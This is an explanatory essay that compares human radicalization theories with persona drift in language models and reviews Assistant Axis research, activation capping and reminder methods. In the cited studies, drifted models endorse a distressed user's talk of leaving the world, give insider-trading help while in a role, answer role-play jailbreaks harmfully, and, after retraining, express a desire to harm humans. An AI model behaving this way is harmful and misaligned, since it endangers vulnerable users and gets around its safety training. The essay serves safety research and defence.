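# Psychological models of radicalization and persona drift in language models

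## Radicalization, personas and the test for a shared mechanism

Radicalization is the process by which a person comes to hold extreme beliefs, or to support or commit extreme acts. Psychologists study it mostly to understand terrorism and political violence, and have proposed many models of it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change character too. In a long conversation, a model that started as a polite helper may begin to write like a mystic, and a model playing an ordinary citizen may express increasing willingness to fight for a belief it first rated as unimportant.

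Some researchers now call this radicalization. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as "a process through which beliefs become progressively more extreme", often with a growing willingness to endorse or commit violence. This definition would fit a person equally well, but it doesn't specify what causes the process, which could be a wounded sense of worth in a person and something quite different in a program.

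### Radicalization in people

Extreme beliefs, support for extreme acts and the acts themselves often occur separately. *Why People Enter and Embrace Violent Groups* (Gómez, Martínez and colleagues, 2021) adopts the psychologist Randy Borum's distinction between "radicalization", the growth of extremist beliefs, and "action pathways", the process of engaging in terrorism. Most people with radical ideas never take part in terrorism, and many terrorists are not thoroughly radical. Gómez and colleagues interviewed former members of the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, a separatist group that fought the Sri Lankan state until 2009. Of the 44 who gave a main reason for joining, 17 said they were coerced; one recalled that he joined "By force when going to school". Former fighters have a motive to claim coercion, so the true share may be lower, but some people clearly commit extreme acts without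 first acquiring extreme beliefs.

Three psychological accounts matter most for the comparison with language models. Arie Kruglanski and colleagues wanted to explain why people join violent groups at all. They trace radicalization to the significance quest, the wish to matter and to be respected. Failure or humiliation can frustrate this wish, and a violent cause offers a way to satisfy it. Their fuller version, the 3N model, adds a narrative that justifies violence and a network of people who approve of it.

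Fathali Moghaddam's staircase model describes terrorism as a climb from a crowded ground floor, where people feel unjustly treated, through five narrowing floors to the violent act. Moghaddam wanted to explain why so few of the many people who share a grievance turn to terrorism.

Identity fusion, which William Swann and colleagues described in the late 2000s, is a feeling of oneness with a group in which the personal self stays active and acts for the group. They used it to explain people's readiness to fight and die for others. According to Čavlović's *Identity and Radicalization* (2024), people become fused with a group through intense shared experience, usually painful, or through a sense of common essence such as kinship.

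These accounts overlap, and none has prevailed. Čavlović, who compares fusion with two other theories of identity, notes that no single explanation covers the whole process up to terrorist behaviour. This matters here because searching for the machine equivalent of a human cause assumes that the human cause is real.

### How a language model comes to have a persona

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers adjust the network until it predicts a huge body of human writing well. This requires more than grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to keep track of what David wants and what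 Linda does not know. Marks and colleagues use "personas" for the characters a network can simulate in this way. In what follows, a persona is the character a language model presents in its answers, including its traits, stated values and manner.

After pre-training alone, a network can already serve as a crude assistant. Developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the network writes the assistant's next turn. One early method placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made another helpful reply the likely continuation. Developers then change the network itself through post-training, in which they reward answers they like and discourage others. This produces the default persona, the helpful assistant that users meet when they give no special instructions. A user or developer can also give the model an assigned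 persona, such as a voter with a given age and religion.

A language model draws each answer *a* from the distribution p(*a* | *c*, *θ*). Here *c* is the context, which is all the text the model reads before that answer, including its own earlier answers, and *θ* is the network's parameters, the numbers set by training. The answer and the user's reply are then added to *c*, while *θ* stays the same. Any change in the model's character during a conversation therefore comes from *c*, which the model partly wrote itself, or from random sampling. For example, an odd remark the model makes at turn five becomes part of the context for turn six. *θ* also stays the same in products that offer "memory", as long as they only save notes and paste them into later contexts.

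Persona drift is a model's movement away from its starting persona during a conversation, without retraining. Retraining changes *θ*, and its effects persist after the user deletes the conversation. Marks and colleagues discuss one example, emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm humans in answers unrelated to code. Because such results come from retraining, applying them to drift requires an extra inference, though sometimes a small one. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and others (2025), who found that prompts and training both shift a model's behavior through the same internal representations of traits such as "evil" or sycophancy.

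Researchers look for such representations in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer the same questions in their default persona and in 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean over the fully played roles from the mean for the default persona. They call the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis. An answer's position along this axis measures how close the model's persona is to the default, so researchers can follow drift turn by turn. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations as it writes. When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from the assistant end, the models took on assigned roles more completely, and stronger steering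 often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

### The context-continuation account

The mechanics suggest a simple explanation of drift. As a conversation fills with heated text, the model produces more of it, because heated text tends to be followed by more heated text. On this context-continuation account, a model writes what usually follows text like its context, with no motive or commitment of its own. Marks and colleagues explain the crude assistant in a similar way, attributing its helpfulness to "the most probable continuations" of a suitably arranged text. They hold that post-training refines the assistant character without changing this overall picture.

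The account makes a substantive claim when it implies that someone who knew the preceding text, and how such texts usually continue, could predict the answer without also knowing the model's internal state. If it meant only that the network computes each answer from the preceding text, it would be true of every answer and so would rule nothing out.

Even so, this rival explanation is hard to rule out, because people wrote the training text. Novels, memoirs and news reports are full of people who feel humiliated, find comrades and turn to revenge. A program that only continued text would reproduce this progression fairly well, so seeing it in a model is weak evidence of a human-like cause. Better evidence should come from cases where people behave differently in writing than in life. For example, insulted loners probably turn violent far more often in stories than in life. If a model's characters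 turned violent as often as those in stories, that would suggest the model was continuing stories.

The words "of its own" raise another problem. To continue the story of Linda and David, the network has to represent David's ambition, and that representation shapes what it writes, but it is unclear whether the network therefore has a motive. Marks and colleagues think it is fraught to attribute goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character, just as a reader does with David. They leave open whether there is agency anywhere outside the assistant character. The present comparison does not require settling whose motive it is. Finding a state resembling a grievance in the activations would not by itself refute the context-continuation account, since a competent author of grievance-filled text would need such a state too.

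### Shared causes and shared curves

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse divided the analogies scientists draw between systems into three parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them with the model of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties that gas molecules and billiard balls share, such as having mass. The negative analogy consists of the properties they do not share, such as the colour of the balls. The neutral analogy consists of the properties that nobody has yet sorted into either group, which give researchers something new to investigate.

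An analogy can rest on many similarities and still be worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) repeats Peter Achinstein's example of two relations that obey the same logical rules, "has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too. Hesse therefore required that the shared properties be causally connected, in the better-known system, to the property the scientist wants to carry over. She also required that no essential property or causal relation of that system be known to fail in the other. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid. On Hesse's view, they had to give up the analogy when they learned that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

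A thermostat and a shivering person show what the causal requirement adds. They look nothing alike, but each has a sensor, a target temperature and a source of heat that starts when the reading falls below the target and stops when it has climbed back. Changing corresponding parts of the two systems has similar effects. Holding a candle near the thermostat's sensor shuts off the boiler in a cold house, and warming the temperature-sensing region of an animal's brain stops the animal from shivering in the cold. Turning up the dial starts the boiler in a room that was already warm enough. A fever raises the body's target in much the same way, so the patient shivers under the blankets.

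Now take a rumour and a fire. Both may start slowly, spread fast and level off when little remains within reach, and one equation can describe both:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here *N* is the number of people who have heard the rumour, or the area burnt, *K* is the number or area within reach, and *r* is the rate of early growth. The likeness between the rumour and the fire is what Hesse called a formal analogy, like the one between a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit. The curve is useful for forecasting when the spread will level off, but it doesn't show how to stop it. Water puts out the fire, while a public denial has to repeat the rumour and may spread it to more people. A gossip who keeps quiet is roughly equivalent to a firebreak, so the comparison has some value here too, but each such similarity needs its own evidence.

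Hesse's critics think she asked for too much. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and crooked path, and guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. His guess was still reasonable, and he concluded only that it should be tested: "Let the experiment be made." A list of resemblances between drifting models and radicalizing people can support an equally modest conclusion, that the comparison deserves an experiment.

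An analogy can also mislead researchers. Nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched the light they emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body, until quantum theory gave a wholly different explanation. An entrenched analogy can also shape the data that researchers collect. Seckin and colleagues take their measures from research on human attitudes, so they score their model's answers for polarization, commitment and acceptance of violence, whatever process produced those answers.

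### The test

These considerations lead to a test with three requirements. A part of a human model has a mechanistic counterpart in a language model if:

1. some identifiable state in the model or its context does the same causal work;
2. interventions on that state have the corresponding effects;
3. the state predicts something that the context-continuation account does not.

A state's causal role is what it responds to and what it brings about, regardless of what the state is made of. On Kruglanski's account, a loss of significance follows humiliation, makes a violent narrative more attractive and eases when the person regains respect. A counterpart in a language model would need similar causes and similar effects. It could be a direction in the activations or a passage in the context. Even a single line in which the character complains that his family despises him might qualify. The requirements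 about intervention and prediction are meant to keep such a line from qualifying too easily.

The demand about intervention rests on the familiar idea that causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) puts it. Causes are unusually easy to manipulate in language models. An experimenter can delete one sentence from a conversation and rerun the rest a thousand times, or steer the activations without changing the text. The Assistant Axis is a handle on character in this sense, since models change character when researchers steer their activations along it. This alone does not make it a counterpart of anything in the human accounts. To correspond to lost significance, for example, a model's position on the axis would also have to shift after the model is slighted and recover when it is treated with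 respect.

Radicalization is hard to study experimentally in people. Seckin and colleagues point out that such an experiment would raise serious ethical problems, and that people would remember the questionnaires, which would then affect the rest of the conversation. Much of what psychologists know about real recruits comes from interviews held years afterwards. An attempt to show that people and models share a mechanism can therefore fail for lack of evidence about people, even when the evidence about the model is excellent.

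The requirement of a distinct prediction is the strictest. One fair way to apply it is to have a second model forecast the first model's next answer from the transcript alone. If some measured state inside the first model improves on that forecast, in the direction the human account implies, then the state contains information that researchers couldn't get from the text. If the text-only forecast is just as good, there is no need to suppose that the first model is doing more than continuing the text.

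The experiment by Seckin and colleagues shows how the test works. They used two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One copy played one of 3,309 personas, each built from a real respondent's answers to the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey. The other copy tried to make one of the persona's beliefs more extreme over thirty turns. Every five turns, the researchers gave the persona a questionnaire and left the questions and answers out of the conversation's context. In control conversations, the second copy discussed the same belief neutrally. The personas scored as more extreme under pressure than in the controls, so the experiment does intervene on the context, but the researchers did not look for a state inside the network.

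Seckin and colleagues considered two simpler explanations, that the scores might creep upward on any question or that the persona might just be agreeable. To check, they also asked about a belief related to the one under pressure and about an unrelated one. A persona that valued time outdoors might answer about fresh air and hard work, and then about whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Scores for the related belief rose along with the main one, while scores for the unrelated belief stayed comparatively low and stable. They conclude that the beliefs of such agents form connected structures.

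The check is good evidence against a general creep in the numbers and weaker evidence against agreeableness. It neither supports nor weakens the context-continuation account, because a speaker who has spent thirty turns praising the outdoors will probably praise fresh air as well, and the conversation gives a reader no reason to expect stronger views about beaches. Seckin and colleagues propose a harder test for future work, in which the persona is confronted with counterarguments afterwards to see whether it keeps its position. That experiment would also need to include the forecast from the transcript, because convinced people often keep their positions when challenged, and so do many convinced characters in fiction.

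## How a language model's persona drifts

Researchers use the term persona drift for two opposite changes. A model can start as the default assistant and take on another character as the conversation proceeds, or it can start in an assigned persona and slip back into the default one. Only the first resembles radicalization, in which an ordinary person becomes more extreme. In the second, a model playing a villain becomes milder as the assigned persona fades.

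In one conversation from Lu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B drifted from its default persona as a simulated user in distress grew attached to it. The model first answered that its goal was to provide assistance. Later it claimed that it had never interacted with anyone like this user, and when the user talked of leaving the world behind, it endorsed the idea.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas*, documented the opposite change. They had seven models play fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. They then cut each conversation off at ten points, from start to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut. The later the cut, the less the answers fitted the character's personality and background, and the more they resembled the answers the same model gave with no assigned persona.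 On most measures, the characters faded more when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when users interviewed the characters about themselves.

The fading also made the models safer. At first the characters complied with harmful requests more often than the default persona did, but they refused more of them as the conversations grew longer. Even the longest conversation filled less than three-quarters of the model's context window, so the models had not run out of space.

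An older explanation for this is that the model's attention to its opening instructions fades. To choose each word, a model gives different weights to the earlier parts of its context. As the conversation grows, the instructions receive a smaller share of the attention and have less influence on the answer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to work by Li and others in 2024, who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation.

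Another finding may explain why the model returns to its default persona. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, into thousands of features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognizable concept or behavior. When they told the model to be a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog, many of the assistant's features stayed active in each role. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every role. Characters in stories that the model wrote lacked nearly all of these assistant features. An assigned persona therefore seems to be the assistant with something added, and it may fade because the additions weaken.

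The experiment by Seckin and colleagues doesn't fit either direction neatly. The assigned personas became more extreme under pressure, whereas fading alone would presumably have pulled them toward the assistant's usual moderation. Fading may therefore have hidden part of the effect of pressure, or it may have exaggerated that effect if a half-faded persona regains the assistant's habit of agreeing with whoever is talking.

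### The Assistant Axis step by step

To measure drift from the default persona, researchers need to know where that persona lies among the others a model could adopt. Lu and colleagues mapped these personas in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help write five instructions for each of 275 roles. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, one for each combination of instruction and question. A further model then judged how fully each answer expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not express it.

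Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role at a middle layer, one of the successive stages in which the network processes text. Each average, called a role vector, is a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in space. Roles that lead a model to compute similar things have role vectors with similar directions.

They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the role vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 of these directions, called components, covered 70% of the variation. The first component had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, and the roles' positions along it were very similar in all three models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran roughly from collective characters such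 as a swarm to individual ones such as a teenager, a distinction relevant to identity fusion.

The default persona lay almost at the edge of the first component, on the consultants' side, and nearer the middle of the others. The largest difference among the characters was thus roughly how much they resembled the assistant. The first component might capture something else in another model, so Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a contrast vector:

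v = m(default) − m(roles)

Here *m*(default) and *m*(roles) are the means for the default persona and for the fully played roles. If *h* is the mean activation of an answer, its position on the axis is the inner product ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, which grows as *h* extends further in the direction of *v*. In the middle layer, the contrast vector and the first component pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

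Much of this axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been pre-trained, and had them complete sentences that began with words such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant end made the completions describe therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals more often, and a religious purpose less often. The default persona apparently draws on characters that the model had already learned from human writing.

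In both Gemma and Llama, the five roles whose activations least resembled the default persona's included the zealot, the fool, the hoarder and the narcissist. The fifth was the poet in Gemma and the procrastinator in Llama. Qwen's bottom five included a pirate and a comedian but no zealot. Most obviously, these characters would all make poor assistants. A model can therefore move a long way down the axis without becoming more extreme in its beliefs, which weakens the comparison with radicalization that the zealot's ranking suggests.

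The axis also differs between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure with Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis closely matched the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.964. Its similarity to their Spanish axis was 0.911, but its similarity to their Swahili axis was only 0.378. They used machine translation without human checks. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gap between English and Swahili. A measure of drift that works in English may be misleading in other languages.

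### Conversations that move the default persona

Lu and colleagues next followed the three models through whole conversations. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in separate runs. The researchers described five users for each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Each user had twenty topics, which gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The models under study received no special instructions, so they began in their default persona.

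In coding and writing, the models moved slightly but stayed within the normal range of the default persona. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further toward the other end of the axis. The same pattern appeared in all three models, whichever model played the user.

The model departed furthest from its default persona after users pressed it to reflect on its own workings or describe what it experiences, confided something painful, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept it in that persona.

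A user can send any of these messages without arguing for a cause, which separates this drift from most accounts of radicalization. Also, in Kruglanski's account the person who feels humiliated is the one who changes, but in the therapy-like conversations the user was distressed and the model's character changed.

The context-continuation account explains this well. People who comfort a grieving friend, or imagine what it is like to be a machine, don't usually write like consultants, so a program continuing such text wouldn't either. Danilov and colleagues found evidence in Gemma 3 4B that fits this explanation. They identified features associated with what they call immersive simulation mode, in which the model writes as a character instead of describing one.

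One of these features was active in every story and in most role-play, but in only 4.3% of the assistant's ordinary answers. That figure rose to 23% when users expressed stress and about 16% when they expressed anger. The assistant's answers could then become theatrical and even include stage directions. Playful messages also activated the feature slightly more often than average, so users didn't have to be distressed. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed the feature, the answers moved back toward the assistant's usual manner. The emotional messages seem to have activated some of the machinery the model uses for fiction.

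Lu and colleagues used language models to play the users. People checked the transcripts, but real users may behave differently. The models they tested were mid-sized open models that answered without a separate reasoning stage, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Whether drift builds up

Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs three of the study's authors, reports that the therapy-like and philosophical conversations made models "steadily drift" away from the assistant. This suggests that each turn adds to the effect of earlier ones, much as a person might become more committed with each meeting of a radical group, but a regression in the study points to a different explanation.

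Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used them to predict where the model's next answer would fall on the Assistant Axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in that position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change in position from the model's previous answer.

Suppose that every message pushed the model some distance from wherever it already was. The latest message should then predict the change well, since it supplied the push. Now suppose instead that each message sets the position afresh. The change between two answers then depends on the last two messages, and a linear regression that uses only the latest one can explain this share of it:

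R² = (1 − ρ)/2

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the positions that successive messages produce. If successive messages were unrelated, *ρ* would be 0 and the regression would explain half of the variance in the change. If a conversation stayed on one subject and *ρ* was 0.8, the regression would explain 10%. This idealized calculation assumes that the message fully determines the position, and random variation in the answers would lower the share further. A model that mostly responded to the latest message could easily produce the low figure that Lu and colleagues found.

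They add the caveat that the user's message itself depends on the earlier conversation. The distressed user began talking about leaving the world behind after Llama had encouraged the attachment, and might not have done so if Llama had answered differently. The user and the model could therefore escalate together even if the model's position depended almost entirely on the last message.

Ordinary requests can also return a model to its default persona. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading. Qwen's answers began far from the default persona, and it gave out unethical information. The user then asked for several practical explanations, including how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's answers returned to the default range. When asked at that point for help obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated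 runs. A few questions about investing would probably not have the same effect on a committed extremist.

A more direct way to test the influence of history is to keep the latest message fixed and vary what comes before it. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CONTEXTECHO*, using recordings of long working sessions, mostly programming sessions in which a model edited files and ran commands. They copied the context at various points, added an unrelated question to the copy and discarded the copy afterwards, so the question could not affect the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of similar length. For example, when asked for its favorite programming language, one model said it had no preference after the filler but chose Python after the real session.

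Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the assistant's usual manner. On questions about the model as a programmer, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. So the earlier conversation can affect a model's answers even when the latest message stays the same. Across 57 sessions, the effect was already present about a tenth of the way in and declined slightly after that.

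The drift also persisted after compaction, in which the software compresses a long context to make room for more text. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03 points. This makes sense if the effect comes from the general character of working text. Shuffled text and text from unrelated sessions produced similar shifts, so the drift did not require a particular sequence of events.

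The 23-model comparison used a transcript that Claude had written, so most of the models were continuing another model's work. Some of the shift may be imitation of Claude's style, as the context-continuation account would predict. The size of the effect also depended heavily on which model did the scoring, and across the larger collection five judges disagreed about whether the average was positive or negative. Ding and colleagues claim only that the models changed how they answered. A model that says it prefers Python has departed from the default persona but has hardly moved toward extremism.

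Newer models are not always more stable. In a September 2026 extension of the original comparison, Claude Opus 5 showed a gap of 1.20 points, larger than any in the original, while GPT-6 showed almost none. Explaining this difference would probably require knowing how their developers trained them.

Some drift may still need several turns. Danilov and colleagues found that Gemma entered immersive simulation mode immediately after emotional messages, while Llama 3.1 8B entered it gradually. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) found that conversations between two models can also settle into characteristic patterns over many turns. Such gradual change is a better candidate for comparison with human stages of commitment, though a model that treats its context as accumulating evidence would also change gradually.

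### Distance from the default and harmful answers

To test whether drift makes harmful behavior more likely, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models a role and a first question, then made an unrelated harmful request, such as asking how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the default persona, the more often the second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers.

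Much of the remaining variation in harmful answers depended on which character the model was playing. The angel and demon personas were similarly far from the default persona, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave them. Leaving the default persona therefore made harmful answers possible but didn't determine whether the model would give them.

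Anyone who read the role instructions for the angel and the demon would expect the demon to be more dangerous, but someone who knew only the model's position on the axis could not tell them apart. In this case, the text contains important information that the axis does not capture. A search for a mechanistic counterpart of radicalization would also need other measurements, such as directions for hostility or approval of violence.

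### Keeping a persona in place

The axis is more useful as a means of intervention. Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which prevents a model's position from falling below a chosen floor *τ*. At each selected layer, they change the activation *h* according to this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

For example, suppose that *v* has length one and the floor is 5. An activation at position 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the rule adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5. An activation at position 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0, so the rule leaves it unchanged. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions in their collection of default and role-played answers, which was close to the average for the default persona. They applied the rule at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

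They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. These told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% ("roughly 50%" in Anthropic's own summary), with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

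Those figures come from prompts that try to change the persona immediately. The evidence on gradual drift is a few conversations that the researchers replayed with capping. In one, the uncapped Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were discovering a new kind of mind. The capped model responded more cautiously and encouraged healthier behavior. In the replay of the conversation about leaving the world behind, the capped Llama recognized signs of serious distress.

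The replays used the same user messages, so a calmer user cannot explain the differences in the answers. This is good evidence that activations along the axis affect how the model responds. The method does not show how a real conversation would have gone, because the simulated user kept escalating no matter how the model answered. A real user might have calmed down after the first cautious reply, or become angry and left.

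Capping also needs separate calibration for each language. Yoo and colleagues found that the average default activation in each of the 30 other languages was below the floor set for English. An English floor would therefore alter the model's ordinary behavior in all of them, usually most in languages with little text online. Steering toward the assistant still worked in the nine languages where they tested it, reducing useful help with harmful requests from 51% to 23%.

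Users without access to a model's activations can try to correct drift by adding text. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that reminded the model that it was an AI without preferences and showed it how to format an answer. Nearly all the models then returned to the assistant's usual manner. This is a weak test of whether the persona had returned, because the reminder practically gave the model the expected answer to questions about its preferences. On new formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of the persona worked just as well as the reminder.

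Leins and colleagues tried several reminders on assigned personas, which drift in the opposite direction. They ran 1,200 conversations in which one of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Language models then rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54 on a questionnaire clinicians use. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 after 28 turns.

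Repeating the full description of the persona slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, while a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method used another model to compare recent answers with early ones and write an instruction about the behaviors that had become too weak or too strong. This slowed the decline by 87%, though the average score still fell to 18.9. Waiting until drift appeared worked no better overall than giving reminders on a fixed schedule, so the content of a reminder seems to matter more than its timing.

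Each reminder, a repeat of the persona description, was in the context for only one reply, and its effect was similarly brief. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of about 0.8 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5.2 points over intervals without one. The comparison is imperfect because the intervals without a reminder include the steep fall at the start. Still, the assigned persona appears to depend heavily on recent text, as the default persona did in the regression by Lu and colleagues. Some of the decline may also come from the conversation itself, since a student who has already described a forgotten assignment has less reason to mention it again.

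A model may also lose an assigned persona because it loses track of who is speaking. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, studied conversations in which one model played a person seeking help and another responded. They relabeled the earlier messages so that each model saw its own lines marked as its own and the other lines as its partner's. All three models tested then drifted less from the initial concerns and emotions of the person they played. The relabeling didn't change the wording of the messages, so the drift it removed came from confusion about the speakers, which none of the human accounts treats as a cause of radicalization.

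## Lost significance and grievance as motives

Nearly everyone wants to matter. According to significance quest theory, this wish becomes urgent in three situations. A person may lose significance through failure, rejection or humiliation. A person may also expect to lose it, like an employee who hears that layoffs are coming. And someone who has lost nothing may see a chance to gain it. *The 3T model of military veteran radicalization and extremism* (Atuel and Castro, 2025) suggests that some recruits join an army partly for the status of a warrior or hero.

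People can also feel a loss of significance when someone slights their group. A man with a good job and a happy family may still feel diminished when someone insults his religion. Including group losses broadens the theory but makes it harder to refute, since almost everyone belongs to a group that someone has slighted.

Most people who want respect also want safety, comfort and love, and these other needs limit what they will do to get it. According to Atuel and Castro, these limits weaken when one need becomes dominant and inhibits the rest. Their example is hunger, which may drive a person to steal when no acceptable way of getting food seems available. Similarly, a person consumed by lost significance may stop caring about prison or death. The theory therefore predicts that as people radicalize, they will become resentful and also less sensitive to consequences that used to deter them.

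A dominant need alone doesn't explain why someone turns to violence, since a humiliated person could train for a marathon or found a charity instead. In the 3N model, the narrative directs the need toward violence, and the network rewards those who act on it. The order can vary. *Radicalization Leading to Violence* (Bélanger, Moyano and colleagues, 2019) describes one route in which a grievance comes first and others in which a person starts with radical relatives or propaganda and acquires the grievance later.

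### Evidence from people

Bélanger and colleagues tested the path to radicalization that starts with a grievance. They surveyed people in three countries, treating social alienation, a feeling of detachment from society, as a form of lost significance. Among 470 Canadians, those who felt more alienated expressed more support for political violence (a correlation of 0.59), and those who supported violence were more willing to join a radical group (0.48). The links were weaker among 422 Pakistani students and 233 Spaniards, for whom alienation correlated with support for violence at 0.31 and 0.25, respectively. Alienation accounted for roughly 35% of the variation in support for violence in the Canadian sample, 10% in the Pakistani sample and 6% in the Spanish sample.

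Each person answered only once, so the surveys can't establish whether people withdrew from society before or after they came to approve of violence. In Pakistan and Spain, the researchers measured respondents' social networks by asking whether the people around them approved of violence. A student could have learned this approval from friends and then withdrawn from society, which would produce the same correlations. The Canadian alienation scale also included statements such as "I strive to be distant from the average Canadian", which people might agree with because they feel humiliated or simply because they dislike other Canadians.

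To test for a causal effect, the researchers ran an experiment with 319 Americans. One group wrote about a time when they had tried to distance themselves from the average American, and the other wrote about a long bout of dental pain. The first group then scored 2.47 on a six-point scale of support for political violence and the second scored 2.21, a borderline statistically significant difference. Dropouts may have inflated the difference. The first group ended up with 130 people and the second with 189, so more people may have given up on the first task, and those with nothing to write about were presumably the least alienated.

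These participants were mostly ordinary members of the public. In *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2017) instead studied nearly 1,500 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Offenders were more likely to have used violence if they had failed at work or in their relationships, or if they had radicals in their social circle. The study compared violent offenders with nonviolent ones, so it doesn't explain why either group became radical. The data also came from public records, and journalists probably look harder for failures in the lives of violent offenders.

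*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test comparing the leading explanations. It measured the twelve strongest correlates from an earlier meta-analysis in 10,407 people from 40 countries. Most participants supported their country's governing party, but those in Muslim-majority countries were Muslims and those in India were Hindus. The outcome was their stated willingness to use violence for that party or religion, for example by attacking people who ridiculed it.

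Three of the twelve factors kept a strong association with this willingness in all the main analyses:

| Factor | What it measures | Coefficient within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Moral neutralization | Justifying violence to oneself | 0.42 |
| Obsessive passion | A rigid, consuming commitment to the cause | 0.29 |
| Perceived discrimination | A sense that others mistreat one's group | 0.24 |

Anger and identity fusion looked important when researchers examined each factor separately, but they added much less when all twelve were analyzed together. The researchers also surveyed 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons. The first two factors were again clearly associated with radical intentions, but the estimate for discrimination was small and compatible with no association.

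Bélanger and colleagues read these results as support for the 3N model. They interpret obsessive passion as the need, moral neutralization as the narrative, and discrimination, which the network amplifies, as a trigger for the need. This is possible, but none of the twelve factors was a direct measure of the wish for significance. A person can feel consumed by a cause because it restores lost self-respect, but also because the cause is urgent or because they enjoy the company of its other supporters. The tournament therefore supports the role of the justifying narrative more clearly than that of the need.

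Self-reports are also hard to interpret because a person who already wants to fight has a reason to describe his group as mistreated, which makes the wish look more honorable. He may also misremember what motivated him. Bélanger and colleagues acknowledge that radical intentions could produce moral justifications rather than result from them, and that some unmeasured factor could produce both.

Personal and collective losses may also have different effects. In *The 3N Model and collective support for extreme measures to combat COVID-19*, Milla, Bélanger and colleagues (2025) analyzed a survey of 62,983 people in 114 countries. People who were lonely, unhappy or short of money were more likely to support measures such as mandatory vaccination, while people who felt their group was worse off than others were less likely to support them. Earlier work by Jasko and others had linked both kinds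 of loss to the same extreme behavior.

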